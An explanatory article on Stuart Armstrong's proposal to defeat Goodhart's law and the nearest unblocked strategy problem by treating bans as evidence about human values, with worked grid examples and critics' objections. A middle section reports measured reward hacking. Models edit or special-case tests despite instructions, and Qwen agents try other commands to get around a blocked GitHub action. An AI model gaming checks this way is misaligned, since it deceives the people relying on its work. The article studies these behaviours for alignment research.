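# Stuart Armstrong on defeating Goodhart's law and the "closest unblocked strategy" problem

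## Goodhart's law and bans that an optimizer works around

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure used in place of a real goal tends to stop tracking that goal once somebody optimises the measure hard. The closest unblocked strategy problem is a related one in artificial intelligence (AI). It arises when designers forbid one bad behaviour and the system settles on the most similar behaviour they forgot to forbid. Stuart Armstrong (2019), in *Defeating Goodhart and the "closest unblocked strategy" problem*, argued that an AI can avoid both problems if it treats a ban as evidence about what people value and stays uncertain enough about the rest of their values. Armstrong, a mathematician by training who researches AI safety, worked in 2019 at the Future of Humanity Institute, a University of Oxford research centre that has since closed.

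Both problems arise from optimisation, which researchers usually describe with a utility function. This function gives every outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. An agent optimises by searching its options for the one that leads to the highest number. If the function captured everything people care about, a harder search would bring better results. In practice people write down a proxy, a simpler goal or measure that stands in for what they want. The owners of a company want a successful business, for example, but pay the manager according to the share price.

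### Goodhart's law and its four variants

Goodhart's law is named after Charles Goodhart, a British economist who wrote in 1975, in work on monetary policy, that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". People have since applied the phrase to several different failures, and *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four of them. Its model has a regulator who cares about a goal G but can see only a proxy M. The regulator accepts every state of the world in which M reaches some threshold, and a higher threshold means stronger optimisation.

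Regressional Goodhart is a statistical effect. If M equals G plus random noise, the cases with the highest M tend to have both a high G and lucky noise. Suppose an employer hires on a test score that is the sum of ability and luck, which vary equally among applicants and both follow a bell curve. Applicants who score 4 points above the average are then, on average, only 2 points above it in ability. The employer still does better with the test than without it, but the gap between score and ability grows with the score. Manheim and Garrabrant hold that no inexact measure can avoid this.

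Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation reaches conditions where nobody has checked the link between proxy and goal. Wind gauges can read too low once the wind exceeds their design limit, so a formula that predicts storm damage from measured wind may work on ordinary days and fail in a hurricane. In causal Goodhart, the regulator's own action breaks the link. For example, a planner might use a model of wind speeds to choose a site for windmills, then build so many there that they change the wind.

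Adversarial Goodhart needs a second party with different goals. The usual example is a story from colonial India, possibly a legend, in which the British authorities paid a reward for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it.

In Armstrong's view, a company's owners know roughly what they want and use the share price because success is hard to measure, whereas an AI's designers cannot define what they want. The AI then pursues whatever proxy they settle for as its own goal, while a company's manager is only judged by the share price.

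### The nearest unblocked strategy

The obvious way to fix a bad proxy is with a patch, a ban or penalty that designers add to an AI's goal to stop one behaviour. *Nearest unblocked strategy* explains why patches work less well than hoped. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wrote the article for Arbital, a website that explained mathematics and AI.

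Suppose an AI ranks its options by how much happiness they produce. In this made-up example, giving people heroin scores 90, giving them cocaine scores 88 and telling them jokes scores 10. If the designers subtract 100 points from heroin alone, its score drops to −10 and cocaine comes first. Cocaine scores well for the same reason as heroin, and the penalty does not address that reason. Jokes would come first only if the penalty happened to cover every drug.

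Yudkowsky's own example has many rounds. Programmers give an AI the goal of making humans happy. At first it sorts files, tells jokes and takes out the rubbish for landladies. Pleased, the programmers add computing power. The AI learns more about the world, and its best plan is now to give people heroin. The programmers notice in time and start patching.

| What the programmers penalise | The plan that then comes first |
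|---|---|
| The AI giving people heroin (−100 points) | Giving them cocaine |
| Every drug on the official list of banned drugs | Inventing a drug that is not on the list |
| The AI forcing any mind-altering drug on people | Building a separate machine that gives them heroin |
| Machines of any kind doing so | Paying humans to do it |
| Anyone giving people such drugs against their will | An advertising campaign for voluntary heroin use |
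| AIs persuading people to take drugs | Rubbish and landladies again |

The apparent success in the last row doesn't last, because the AI keeps growing more capable until the programmers can no longer edit its goal against its will. It then finds an option that no patch covers: altering human brains to produce extreme amounts of their own opiates, and looking after the twitching bodies. The story also assumes conditions that favor the programmers. The AI lets them see each plan before it happens, does not deceive them and accepts every edit until the last.

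### Why a longer list of bans does not help

In a small world, a list of bans can be complete. If an agent playing noughts and crosses must stay out of the centre square, anyone can check the other eight squares and confirm that none of them works like the centre. According to Arbital's article, the problem should arise only when three conditions hold. The AI has to choose by consequences, or run some other search that would find a similar option for the same reason. The domain has to be too rich for anyone to check every option similar to a banned one. And the designers must be unable to state exactly what they value in that domain. Chess is rich enough, but its rules define checkmate exactly, so nobody has to patch a chess program's definition of winning.

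Outside games, the last condition is the hard one to escape. "Poisonous" is a single word, but the set of molecules it covers is so irregular that no short chemical description picks it out. Yudkowsky thinks "make people happy, but not in some horrible way" has the same problem, because it sounds like a simple instruction but depends on an enormous amount of unstated detail. Designers who could spell out that detail could put it in the goal and would need no bans. Otherwise, they have only examples of bad behaviour, and a handful of examples will not define the whole boundary.

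A period without problems after a patch is also weak evidence of safety, because the programmers can conclude only that their bans cover the options the AI can think of now. A more capable AI will think of others. Yudkowsky compares this to companies that respond to a new law by switching to the most similar practice its wording still allows. He would rather have an AI choose from approved kinds of action than from every conceivable action that isn't banned.

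In a comment on the Arbital article, Paul Christiano, another AI alignment researcher, accepted the reasoning but doubted that it mattered much. He thought people were unlikely to build a system to maximise some goal minus an improvised penalty, because the approach looks hopeless from the start. Yudkowsky replied that they probably disagreed instead about whether advanced AI will end up maximising anything over a rich set of options. He expected that it would, even if it was designed not to.

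### Measurements on current models

Current language models don't fit either man's picture neatly. Nobody gives them an explicit utility function. Developers train them partly by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score, and users then give them bans in ordinary words. Still, the models often reach a high score in ways nobody intended, which researchers call reward hacking. Several teams have tested what happens when someone forbids it.

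Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, came closest to reproducing Yudkowsky's rounds of patching. They built 72 simulated settings with rules to exploit, some taken from real regulations such as those on air fares and drug patents, and trained an open model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, to maximize its score. Each time the model found a loophole, the system added a ban on it to the next prompt, and any later plan that broke a ban received no reward. They ran this process for 100 rounds in five settings. The best scores came early, but the model kept finding new loopholes to the end, and some later plans reused an old trick, adapted to the wording of the bans. When the team multiplied the penalties in the scoring rules by factors from 0 to 20, heavier penalties delayed the first loophole but barely changed the share of known loopholes that the model rediscovered.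 Because another language model ran the simulator, these results are evidence about the mechanism but only weak evidence about how often real institutions would suffer.

*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey for MIRI, reports a similar case from AI development, in which the team behind the Qwen models blocked certain actions on the code-sharing site GitHub and its AI agents tried to get around the block with other commands.

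Most experiments test a ban given to the model once, as an instruction. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered coding tasks so that the tests contradicted the written specification and a program could pass only by cheating. They told the models not to modify the tests, but GPT-5 still passed 54% of the tasks in one set based on real software projects. Sometimes it edited the tests anyway, and sometimes it wrote a program that recognised the exact test and returned the required answer, or that redefined "equals" so that every comparison came out true. Making the test files read-only worked well against Claude Opus 4.1, which had mostly cheated by editing them, but didn't prevent the other methods. A stricter prompt, which told the model to stop and report a flawed test, cut GPT-5's cheating from 92% to 1% on a set of simpler problems, but a similar change on the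 software projects cut it only from 66% to the 54% above.

Banning a specific exploit helps, up to a point. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) forbade the exploit they were measuring in each of eight settings. Exploit rates fell for every model except one that had started low. They fell close to zero in a task about logging sales but changed much less in coding. The researchers add that real users could not write such precise bans, because nobody knows the full range of possible exploits. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) tested a general ban. They planted ways to cheat in three puzzle games, including a hidden file with the solution, and explicitly told five models not to hack. Cheating became less common but did not disappear.

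Ozer and Nti (2026) report the newest numbers in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*. They gave seven models 20 small programming tasks, each with five tests, one of which contradicted the specification. They told the models not to change the test file, but also that a task would count as accepted when all tests passed. The models cheated in 467 of 840 runs. They edited the test file in only 27 of these, and in the other 440 they made their own program fit the faulty test. For example, Gemini 3.6 Flash wrote a correct search program and then added a line that returned the wrong answer for the one list in the faulty test. Two Claude models never cheated. This split looks like the closest unblocked strategy, but Ozer and Nti ran no version without the ban, so we don't know how many models would have edited the file if allowed to.

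Another version of the experiment used clearer instructions, which stated that the specification takes priority over a test that contradicts it, that the models should leave such a test failing rather than fit their code to it, and that reporting the conflict was an acceptable result. No model cheated in 280 runs, whereas the five models that had cheated before had done so in 88% of the comparable runs. The added text both banned the neighbouring exploit by name and established which of two conflicting instructions took priority, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

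## Treating a ban as evidence about what people value

Designers can explicitly forbid a neighbouring exploit only if they have thought of it. To address the exploits they haven't thought of, Armstrong proposes that the AI treat "avoid X" as something a person said, and work out what it implies about everything the person didn't mention.

Armstrong's argument starts from the difference between a goal that is hard to measure and one that is hard to define. A company's owners would gain little by giving the manager a long statement of what success means and how unsure they are about it. The manager knows the business better than they do and has other interests, so a complicated target would mostly offer more ways to cheat. The owners need a simple target they can check. An AI that really has V as its goal has no other interests, so its designers can include their doubts in V along with their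 best guess.

Armstrong assumes that designers can install a goal and that the AI will really pursue it. Current language models have no explicit goal of that kind, and one trained on its designers' doubts might learn to recite them without acting on them. Somebody would then have to check its behaviour, as the owners check the manager's.

### From one vase to all vases

Armstrong had tried out part of the idea in 2017, in *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*. A cleaning robot rushes through its work and knocks over a white vase. Its owners ban breaking white vases, so the robot breaks a blue one, and a few rounds later they are banning the breaking of black vases with cloisonné enamel. Armstrong suggested that the robot should treat these bans, or patches, as examples and learn what they have in common. Even the first patch requires some learning, because "white vase" has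 to cover white vases in every room and every kind of light. He then asked a much harder question, whether an AI given bans on breaking vases, vacuuming the cat, bleaching paintings and obeying drunk people could infer that it must not imprison small children. He didn't know, and he also worried that the AI might instead learn to manipulate the people who write the patches.

One commenter thought the inference was natural, since a child whose grandfather shouts at him for breaking a white vase doesn't conclude that he may break other things. Another pointed out that the approach works only if the rule people want is simpler than the rules they don't want. "Don't break vases" is simpler than "don't break white vases", so a learner that prefers simple rules will learn the right one. But if people reward an AI by pressing a button, the simplest rule that fits its experience may be "get the button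 pressed". Armstrong later commented that he no longer really agreed with the post.

In 2019 Armstrong supported the same premise with an analogy to image recognition. A neural network could in principle call a picture a dog only if it nearly matched a dog photo in its training data, and call everything else a cat. The networks people use in practice learn a wider and vaguer concept, of which the photos are examples. Armstrong asked whether an AI could similarly get from our attempts to define "friendliness" to the concept itself.

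The comparison is encouraging, but it makes the problem look easier than it is. A network that sorts photos gets thousands of labelled examples and doesn't control which pictures it will see. An AI with a handful of bans has much less to learn from, and because it searches for high-scoring options, it will tend to find the cases where its concept is wrong.

Current models sometimes infer an unstated goal, but unreliably. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, put four language models into small grid worlds and showed them the grid and the available moves, but did not describe the goal. In one world, the visible reward came from stepping on arrows around a racetrack, while a hidden score measured the intended goal of completing laps. GPT-5-mini stepped on and off a single arrow and got a hidden score of 13. Qwen3-235B-Thinking drove proper laps and got 48, about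 the maximum. A related Qwen model without the extended reasoning scored −9, and only 22 when told to complete laps. Qwen3-235B-Thinking also did well on a test of accepting shutdown, but this was because it mistook the shutdown square for an object to collect. When Çağatan and Zhao trained smaller models directly on the visible reward, the gap between the visible and hidden scores grew.

### The robot and the vases

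Armstrong writes the AI's goal as V = W + Δ, where W is the designers' best attempt to state what people really value (U), and Δ represents their uncertainty about how far W is from U. His example is a robot that has to cross a grid to reach a flag and loses 1 point per turn. If that is the whole goal, the robot runs over a baby on the way. If the designers subtract 100 points for running over babies, the robot steers around the baby and crushes some vases, which is the nearest unblocked strategy.

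In the next version the grid contains six types of object whose value the robot doesn't know. People label only some examples, and the system generalises from these that people value about one object in six, at 10 points each, a tenth of the value of a baby. Crushing an unknown object therefore loses 10 × 1/6, or about 1.67 points, on average. The best route takes 9 turns and crushes two objects, so its expected score is −9 − 10(2/6) = −12.33.

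This is better than crushing whatever the designers forgot to mention, but it isn't very careful. If the probabilities that people value each of the two objects are independent, the chance that people value at least one is 1 − (5/6)², or 31%. The robot accepts that risk because avoiding it would take too many turns.

How many extra turns the robot will take to avoid crushing an object depends on p, the probability that the object matters. Armstrong gives a score only for the route above, but says that at p = 1/3 the robot would switch to a route that crushes one object. This implies that the second route takes more than 10.67 turns, because the robot doesn't choose it at p = 1/6, and fewer than 12.33, because it does at p = 1/3. If the robot moves one square at a time and never diagonally, any two routes to the flag differ by an even number of turns, so the second route must take 11. The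 two routes then score the same at p = 0.2, where 9 + 20p = 11 + 10p.

| Chance p that an object matters | Score of the two-object route (9 turns) | Score of the one-object route (11 turns, inferred) |
|---|---|---|
| 1/12 | −10.67 | −11.83 |
| 1/9 | −11.22 | −12.11 |
| 1/6 | −12.33 | −12.67 |
| 1/5 | −13.00 | −13.00 |
| 1/3 | −15.67 | −14.33 |

A third route avoids every object. By the same reasoning, it takes at least 15 turns, so at 10 points per object the robot would choose it only if p were 0.4 or higher.

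### When people are overconfident

The robot behaves well only if its value of p is accurate, and Armstrong expects people to set p too low. They are much better at seeing afterwards that the robot should have spared a vase than at listing in advance everything it should spare. He compares this to the planning fallacy, in which people underestimate how long a project will take even when they try to correct for it. The usual remedy is to look at how long similar projects took and ignore the details of one's own plan. An AI could do something similar with people's statements about their values.

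Suppose people turn out, in hindsight, to value one object in three. They first tell the robot that they value one in twelve. They raise the estimate to one in nine after it crushes too many things, then to one in six after hearing repeatedly that they underestimate, and stop there. The robot has a record of these estimates and of how each correction fell short. It infers that one in six is still too low, moves to one in three by itself and takes the one-object route.

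The table shows that if each object has a one in three chance of being valued, the two-object route scores −15.67 and the one-object route −14.33. The robot had calculated a 31% chance of crushing something valued on the two-object route, but the real chance was 56%. On the one-object route it is 33%. The robot's estimate of its risk has therefore risen slightly, from 31% to 33%, even though the real risk has fallen by more than a third.

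Armstrong doesn't give a rule that would take the robot to exactly one in three. The estimates of one in twelve, one in nine and one in six continue naturally to one in three, but the robot couldn't tell from them alone that it should stop there. It could learn this from complaints, since a robot that has crushed 30 objects and heard complaints about 10 can estimate p directly. But it has to break things to collect this data, and people have to notice and object, so the method suits vases better than harm that is permanent or hard to see.

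Charlie Steiner raised another difficulty in a comment on the post. The AI must learn people's values from a model of their behaviour, but the model that predicts behaviour best may not represent values at all. A particle-by-particle simulation of a person would predict every complaint without containing anything recognisable as a preference. Steiner called this a "nearest unblocked model" problem and thought the AI would have to judge models by more than their predictions, though nobody had worked out the other criteria.

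### Wei Dai's questions

Armstrong turns the example into a general procedure with four steps:

1. Designers give the AI W, their best current estimate of U.
2. They add the uncertainties they know about in how W relates to U.
3. The AI works out from people's later behaviour how well they described those uncertainties, and corrects the description.
4. Designers and AI repeat steps 2 and 3 for other kinds of uncertainty.

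The robot was uncertain about only one thing, the share of objects that people value. In reality people may value some objects more than others, want at least one of a kind to survive but not care about the rest, or value certain objects only in pairs. They may also be unsure of things they have no words for yet. Armstrong's example is the idea that human values are complex and fragile. Before anyone had stated it, nobody could have given an AI an estimate of how complex values are, because nobody knew there was anything to estimate. He adds that several of his own ideas should have brought W closer to U, but each made him more uncertain by showing how much was still missing.

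Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI risk, asked what exactly the designers would hand over in step 2, such as a probability distribution over U or over the difference between U and W. The answer is clear enough in the grid example, where each object has a one-in-six chance of being worth 10 points and is otherwise worth nothing, but Armstrong gave no answer for human values in general. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) shows one possible approach. It treats the true reward as a random variable and the proxy as a second one that depends on it, so a proxy changes the probabilities of the possible true rewards without settling which one is correct. Δ would then be the remaining uncertainty. John Maxwell, another commenter, would have dropped the explicit W and given the system examples labelled with probabilities, letting it request more labels where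 they would be most informative. Armstrong thought this could work too, but he was more worried that people would misjudge their own uncertainty about unfamiliar conditions.

Wei Dai's other main question was how step 3 could reveal an uncertainty that the designers had left out. Suppose a certain kind of computation is terrible, perhaps because it involves suffering. The designers give it a value of 0 in W and include no doubt about it in Δ, so the AI is certain that it doesn't matter. Bayesian updating can't correct this, because it multiplies each hypothesis's prior probability by how well the hypothesis fits the evidence, and a prior of zero stays at zero. If the designers had left a one-in-a-million chance that the computation was bad, evidence that fitted this hypothesis a thousand times better than the alternative would raise that chance to about one in a thousand.

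Armstrong replied that this last part of the post was "aspirational" and underdeveloped. He said his main point was that an AI can avoid Goodhart's law in some circumstances, and he was speculating about how to extend that. The AI only had to be uncertain enough that a decent U was among the candidates, and to avoid behaving too badly; it didn't have to arrive at the best possible U. He ends the post more confidently, writing that no Goodhart problem remains if we account properly for all our uncertainty. But he also concedes in the post that some human uncertainty might not fit into any model the AI could have of Δ.

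Work on robots offers a partial answer to Wei Dai's second question. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) considered a robot arm whose owner keeps pushing it down because she wants it to carry cups close to the table. The robot's hypotheses about what she cares about don't include distance from the table. An ordinary learning robot would pick whichever hypothesis fits her pushes least badly. Theirs also estimates a number, β, for how closely her behaviour follows each hypothesis. A β of 0 means she might as well be acting at random. If β is low for every hypothesis, the robot treats its hypotheses as probably incomplete and relies less on what it has inferred from her pushes.

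This detects that a value is missing, but not which one. Bobu and colleagues say it fails more easily as the robot's set of hypotheses gets richer, because one of them is more likely to explain a correction by accident. The robot then needs far more corrections before it can detect that none of them fits. Their tests covered only arm movements, with few hypotheses. In Wei Dai's example, people may make no corrections at all if they don't know that the computation is happening or that it is bad.

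One could try to fix this by adding uncertainty about Δ itself, but that second layer could also be wrong. Abram Demski, an alignment researcher, accepts this regress in *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity*. He assumes that no level will be perfectly specified and wants the system to keep learning at all of them. People can give explicit feedback on only a few levels, so what the system learns on one has to carry over to the others.

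### Inverse reward design

Before Armstrong wrote his post, *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) had formalized the idea that a stated goal is evidence of what its designer wants. The paper compares this to ordinary conversation. People who hear that some of the apples are red usually conclude that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant "all" would have said so. A robot can interpret a reward function similarly, by considering what the designer would have written if they had wanted something else.

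The method assumes that designers tend to choose rewards that produce good behaviour in the environment they have in mind. In the letters used above, the probability that a designer who wants U writes down W is

P(W | U) ∝ exp(β × E[U | W]).

E[U | W] is the average true value of what the robot does in the training environment when it follows W. The parameter β measures how good the designer is at choosing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives P(U | W) ∝ P(W | U) × P(U), where P(U) is the robot's prior probability for U.

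Suppose Alice programs a robot to reach a target and to prefer dirt to grass, and she never thinks of lava. In one candidate for U lava is harmless, and in another it carries a 100-point penalty. Her training map has no lava, so she would have written the same W in either case. The robot learns something about grass from W, but the two candidates for U remain as probable as before.

Treating the ban as evidence achieves less in Armstrong's grid example than he wanted. If the designers pictured a map with babies but no vases, their ban on crushing babies would not change the robot's estimate of how much vases matter unless P(U) already linked the two. P(U) could do this by, for instance, making other objects more likely to matter once one does.

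Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also use the uncertainty differently. They note that an agent which maximises its expected score behaves as if it were certain of the average of all the candidates. In a made-up example, a shortcut across lava saves 2 turns, and the lava is equally likely to be worth +10 or −10. The average is 0, so the robot takes the shortcut. The team therefore adopted a conservative rule, under which the robot samples candidates for U and picks the route whose worst score among them is highest. In the example, the robot then counts the lava as −10 and goes around.

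Armstrong's grid needs no such rule because he assumes that an unknown object is worth either 10 points or nothing, never a negative amount, so crushing one is bad on average. A robot that was certain each object was worth exactly 1.67 points would take the same routes. The robot's caution therefore comes from knowing in which direction the designers are likely to be wrong. This is consistent with Armstrong's earlier post *Using expected utility for Good(hart)*, where he argued that ordinary expected-utility maximisation can work if it accounts for all our knowledge as well as all our uncertainty.

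In the experiments by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, lava covered 5% of the test maps and none of the training map. Robots that took the reward literally often drove into it, while robots that combined the inference with the conservative rule largely avoided it. In another test, two sensors that had always agreed during training now disagreed, because one identified lava as the target. The robot went to the square that both sensors identified as the target. It could also avoid lava without a lava detector, using 50 raw measurements of each square. It did considerably worse when the designer's reward depended on a classifier that could label only dirt, grass and targets. Such a reward is not a simple weighted sum of the raw measurements, so it was harder for the robot to infer what else the designer might have wanted.

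Their conservative rule has two drawbacks. The robot avoids unfamiliar things even when they are good, like the giant pot of gold in the team's example. The rule also depends on where the designers put the zero point. If one option scores zero under every candidate, the robot will choose it unless the alternative is better under all of them.

The inference works only if the robot's prior includes a reasonable approximation to U, which brings back Wei Dai's question about what the designers left out. The inference also treats designers' mistakes as random. The team left systematic bias to later work, and Armstrong's people, who always guess too low, are systematically biased. A follow-up, *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), still assumes that the robot knows the training environment and the set of rewards the designer chose from. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated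 Proxies* (2026) plans for the worst case among all true rewards that have a given correlation with the proxy, but designers have to fix that correlation in advance. Overconfident designers would set it too high, and the method has no equivalent of Armstrong's third step, in which the AI would discover this and correct it.

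## When uncertainty about values prevents Goodhart effects

The robot in the grid avoided unknown objects because it had information about which way its designers were likely to be wrong. An AI that is uncertain but lacks this information behaves exactly as it would if it were certain.

### Errors that cancel out

Armstrong made this point in October 2019, in *All I know is Goodhart*. Let D = U − V be the difference between what people value (U) and the AI's goal (V). (Armstrong calls this difference W, but it is not the W used above.) Suppose the AI gives every possible D the same probability as its opposite, −D. If a plan is 5 points better than its V score under one candidate for D, it is 5 points worse under an equally likely one. These differences average to zero for every plan, so the AI maximises V.

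In practice, people rarely think the errors are symmetric. In Armstrong's example, a factory's AI maximises the number of straight pieces of metal (V), while its owners want nails (U). As the AI takes over more of the world's metal, V rises and U collapses. If the error, D = U − V, had the opposite sign, the owners would want V − D, or twice the number of metal pieces minus the number of nails, which nobody wants.

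An AI can use this knowledge. Suppose the factory makes 10 pieces of metal under a default plan and 100 under the plan that maximises V, and the AI knows only that people would prefer the default. Then D must be more than 90 points lower under the maximising plan. This rules out at least half of the candidates for D, and the AI no longer chooses the maximising plan. But as one commenter pointed out, the AI has learned about only one plan. It can pick another that scores very high on V, as it would with any other patch.

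Another commenter showed that an AI can know about Goodhart's law and still not know when to stop increasing V. Suppose U = x + 2y, V = x, and x and y together can't exceed 20. Starting from x = 2 and y = 10, the AI raises U from 22 to 30 by increasing x to 10. After that it can increase x only by reducing y, and U falls to 20 by the time y reaches 0. But if each unit of y were worth only half a point, U would keep rising until x reached 20, so the AI has to know roughly how much y is worth to know when to stop.

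Symmetric noise in a measurement is different because it leads to regressional Goodhart. In *AISC team report* (2023), participants in the AI Safety Camp research programme simulated proxies whose errors averaged zero but varied much more for some options than for others. The highest scores came mostly from the noisiest options. As the proxy score increased, the expected true value therefore rose at first and then fell back towards the average, so an AI with correct beliefs about the noise would choose an option with a moderate score. If those beliefs were wrong, it would be maximising another flawed proxy, its own estimate of the expected value.

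### Diminishing returns and fragile values

Armstrong had given the AI more useful knowledge in his 2018 post, *Using expected utility for Good(hart)*. The AI has a budget of 1,000 to divide among 1,005 variables, and spending c on a variable raises it from 0 to √c. People care about 105 of the variables. The AI can identify five of these and knows that the other 100 are among the remaining 1,000.

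If the AI's goal includes only the five known variables, it spends 200 on each and nothing on the rest. If the goal is the average of all 105, each unknown variable has a one in ten chance of being included. With square-root returns, the best amount to spend on a variable is proportional to the square of that chance, so the AI spends about 66.7 on each known variable and 0.667 on each unknown one. In Armstrong's third version, the goal is the lowest of the 105, because human values may be fragile in the sense that losing any one of them would ruin the outcome. The AI then raises all the variables equally.

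| The AI's goal | Each known variable | Each unknown variable | Average of the 105 | Lowest of the 105 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the 5 known | 14.1 | 0 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Average of all 105 | 8.2 | 0.82 | 1.17 | 0.82 |
| Lowest of all 105 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Averaging works fairly well here only because returns diminish. If they were linear, money spent on a known variable would add ten times as much expected value as the same amount spent on an unknown one, and the AI would again ignore the other 1,000. Armstrong's full example also includes some variables that cost 40 times as much to raise. Averaging leaves these barely above zero, so he proposed using the lowest value instead of the average. With 40 such variables, the chance that people care about at least one is over 98%, and the AI raises them all.

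The third goal is still a utility function, and the AI maximises its expected value. The minimum describes what people want; it isn't a conservative rule under which the AI prepares for the worst candidate utility function. Armstrong made the problem easier, though, by giving the AI a complete list of variables, none of which could do harm.

### Demski's objections

A Bayesian mixture is an average of candidate utility functions, each weighted by its probability. Demski (2019), in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, asked why it should be safe to optimise a mixture of flawed proxies when it isn't safe to optimise any of them alone. The mixture might be closer to the truth and withstand more optimisation, but he saw no reason why it wouldn't eventually fail just as badly.

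One defence is that nobody can do better than to average over their uncertainty. Demski agreed that this holds if the probabilities are objectively right or represent the designers' beliefs exactly, but he thought neither was realistic. Bayesian guarantees usually rest on a weaker assumption, realizability, which means that the correct hypothesis is among those the AI considers. He doubted this too, because the world is far more complicated than any model inside it, and people may not have an exact utility function.

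Demski also wanted calibration, meaning that the AI's estimates should not be systematically too high or too low. Suppose plans that an AI scores above 0.99 turn out to be worth 0.5 on average. A calibrated learner would lower its estimates for those plans and perhaps choose one scored at 0.989 instead. A Bayesian learner might not, if none of its hypotheses allows for this pattern. Armstrong's robot, which learned that people's estimates were too low, does something like calibration. But calibration needs repeated experience, so Demski thought it would help with regressional Goodhart and much less with extreme cases that the AI has rarely seen.

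His most concrete objection was that an AI maximizing a weighted average of candidate utility functions can sacrifice the true one whenever its weight is below one half. Suppose plans score from 0 to 10 on each candidate, and the true one has a weight of 40%. Plan A scores 5 on every candidate. Plan B scores 0 on the true one and 10 on all the others, so its weighted average is 6, and the AI chooses it.

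Armstrong replied in the comments that this is a danger only if the true utility is roughly linear in resources. Suppose an AI divides 100 units of a resource between two candidates weighted 40% and 60%. With linear returns, it gives all of it to the likelier candidate. With square-root returns, it gives the less likely one about 31 units. Steep losses also help, since plan B's average would be −34 if it scored −100 on the true candidate. Armstrong agreed that realizability was necessary, and thought that extra information of this kind would reduce Goodhart effects but might not eliminate them.

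Demski agreed that the argument needed more assumptions, but wasn't sure they should be about resources. He preferred to start from how an AI learns its candidate values. Since the candidates all generalise from the same data, they should agree on a lot, which makes it harder to satisfy some while completely failing others. He didn't think this was quite enough either.

Another commenter expected the AI to ask for clarification whenever a plausible candidate gave a plan a very low score. Demski answered that asking has downsides, so at some point the AI will act on whatever uncertainty remains. Some candidates would still give the plan a low score, but the others would outweigh them. As an alternative to averaging, he mentioned multiplying the candidates' scores after raising each to the power of its candidate's weight. Plan A would then score 5 and plan B 0. He expected this rule to have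 other problems, but it shows that sacrificing a candidate results from averaging.

David Manheim, who helped classify the four variants of Goodhart's law, agreed that uncertainty alone would not fix the regressional and extremal ones. He was more hopeful about causal Goodhart when there is no adversary. If an AI believes endorphins are all that people want, it might fill the universe with drugged rats. If it instead gives half the weight to a different measure of life satisfaction, it has a reason to produce real satisfaction, which also involves endorphins.

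Demski was less optimistic, and imagined an AI that considers making paperclips and making staples equally likely to be the right goal. An object that served as both would satisfy both goals, but if it took more than twice as much material as a paperclip, the AI would do better to make only paperclips. Manheim's argument therefore depends on how well one outcome can satisfy several possible goals.

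### When ignoring a value is optimal

In December 2019 Armstrong argued that an AI is sometimes right to ignore one of the candidates for what people value. In his example, a robot stands between two squares. It believes there is a 50.1% chance that people want it to spend time on the left square and a 49.9% chance that they want it on the right. Each turn on the correct square is worth 1 point, so the robot should go left and stay there.

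Staying on the left is better than constantly moving between the squares, although it looks like a Goodhart effect because a tiny difference in probability makes the second possibility irrelevant. Over 100 turns, staying is worth 50.1 points on average, while moving is worth only about 25, because the robot spends half its time in the middle. Before learning which square was more likely, even someone who wanted the robot on the right would have agreed to the policy of picking the more likely one.

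Small changes to the example alter the result. If a square's value declines with each visit, even slowly, the robot keeps returning to both squares, however unequal the probabilities. If a compromise square is worth 0.7 under the first candidate and 0.5 under the second, its expected value is 0.60 per turn, and the robot goes there. But the robot also prefers a square worth 1.5 under the first candidate and −0.1 under the second, which has an expected value of 0.70, and it then actively harms a value it would otherwise have ignored.

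Armstrong concluded that people fear Goodhart effects because they know things about their values that the AI's candidate utility functions leave out. For example, their values have diminishing returns and may be harder to satisfy than the simple alternatives. Designers can correct for differences in difficulty by rescaling the candidates. Armstrong thought it was harder to deal with learning systems' bias toward simple hypotheses, which may lead them to assign the true utility function a very low probability just because it is complicated.

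### The mixture and the worst-case rule

The conservative rule that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used, which judges a plan only by its worst score, avoids these questions of weight. Armstrong compared it with the mixture in *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* (2021). He divided variables into valuable things that simply add up, necessities without which those things are worthless, and dangers that become disastrous below zero. With some slips in the post's formulas corrected, a candidate utility function is

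(sum of the valuable things) × (1 if every real necessity is above zero, otherwise 0) − (sum of e^(−v) over every real danger v).

Suppose the AI has ten candidate necessities, of which one is real, and there are no dangers. If it gives up one of the ten, everything else has a 90% chance of keeping its value. An AI that maximizes the mixture will do this if the value of the rest rises by more than 11%, because 0.9 × 1.11 is about 1. It will give up five only if the value of the rest more than doubles. An AI that follows the worst-case rule never gives up any of them, because under one candidate the lost variable was the real necessity.

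If the ten included the existence of conscious minds, many people would prefer the worst-case rule. Armstrong's counterexample has a trillion trillion candidate necessities, only one of them real, and an AI following the rule still won't risk any of them. The rule also works badly when one candidate necessity is already below zero. The worst score is then zero whatever else happens, so the AI would give up almost everything valuable for a tiny chance of restoring that one.

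Armstrong argued generally that designers can build any good reason for caution into the mixture, though he said he had not fully proved this. If they find an 11% gain too small, they can assign the loss of a necessity a value below zero. He conceded that people might be too clever when they build such mixtures, in which case the cruder rule could be safer in practice.

The mixture tolerates some mistakes. If designers think two of the ten necessities are real instead of one, the required gain rises from 11% to 25%. But if they leave a necessity out, the mixture doesn't protect it.

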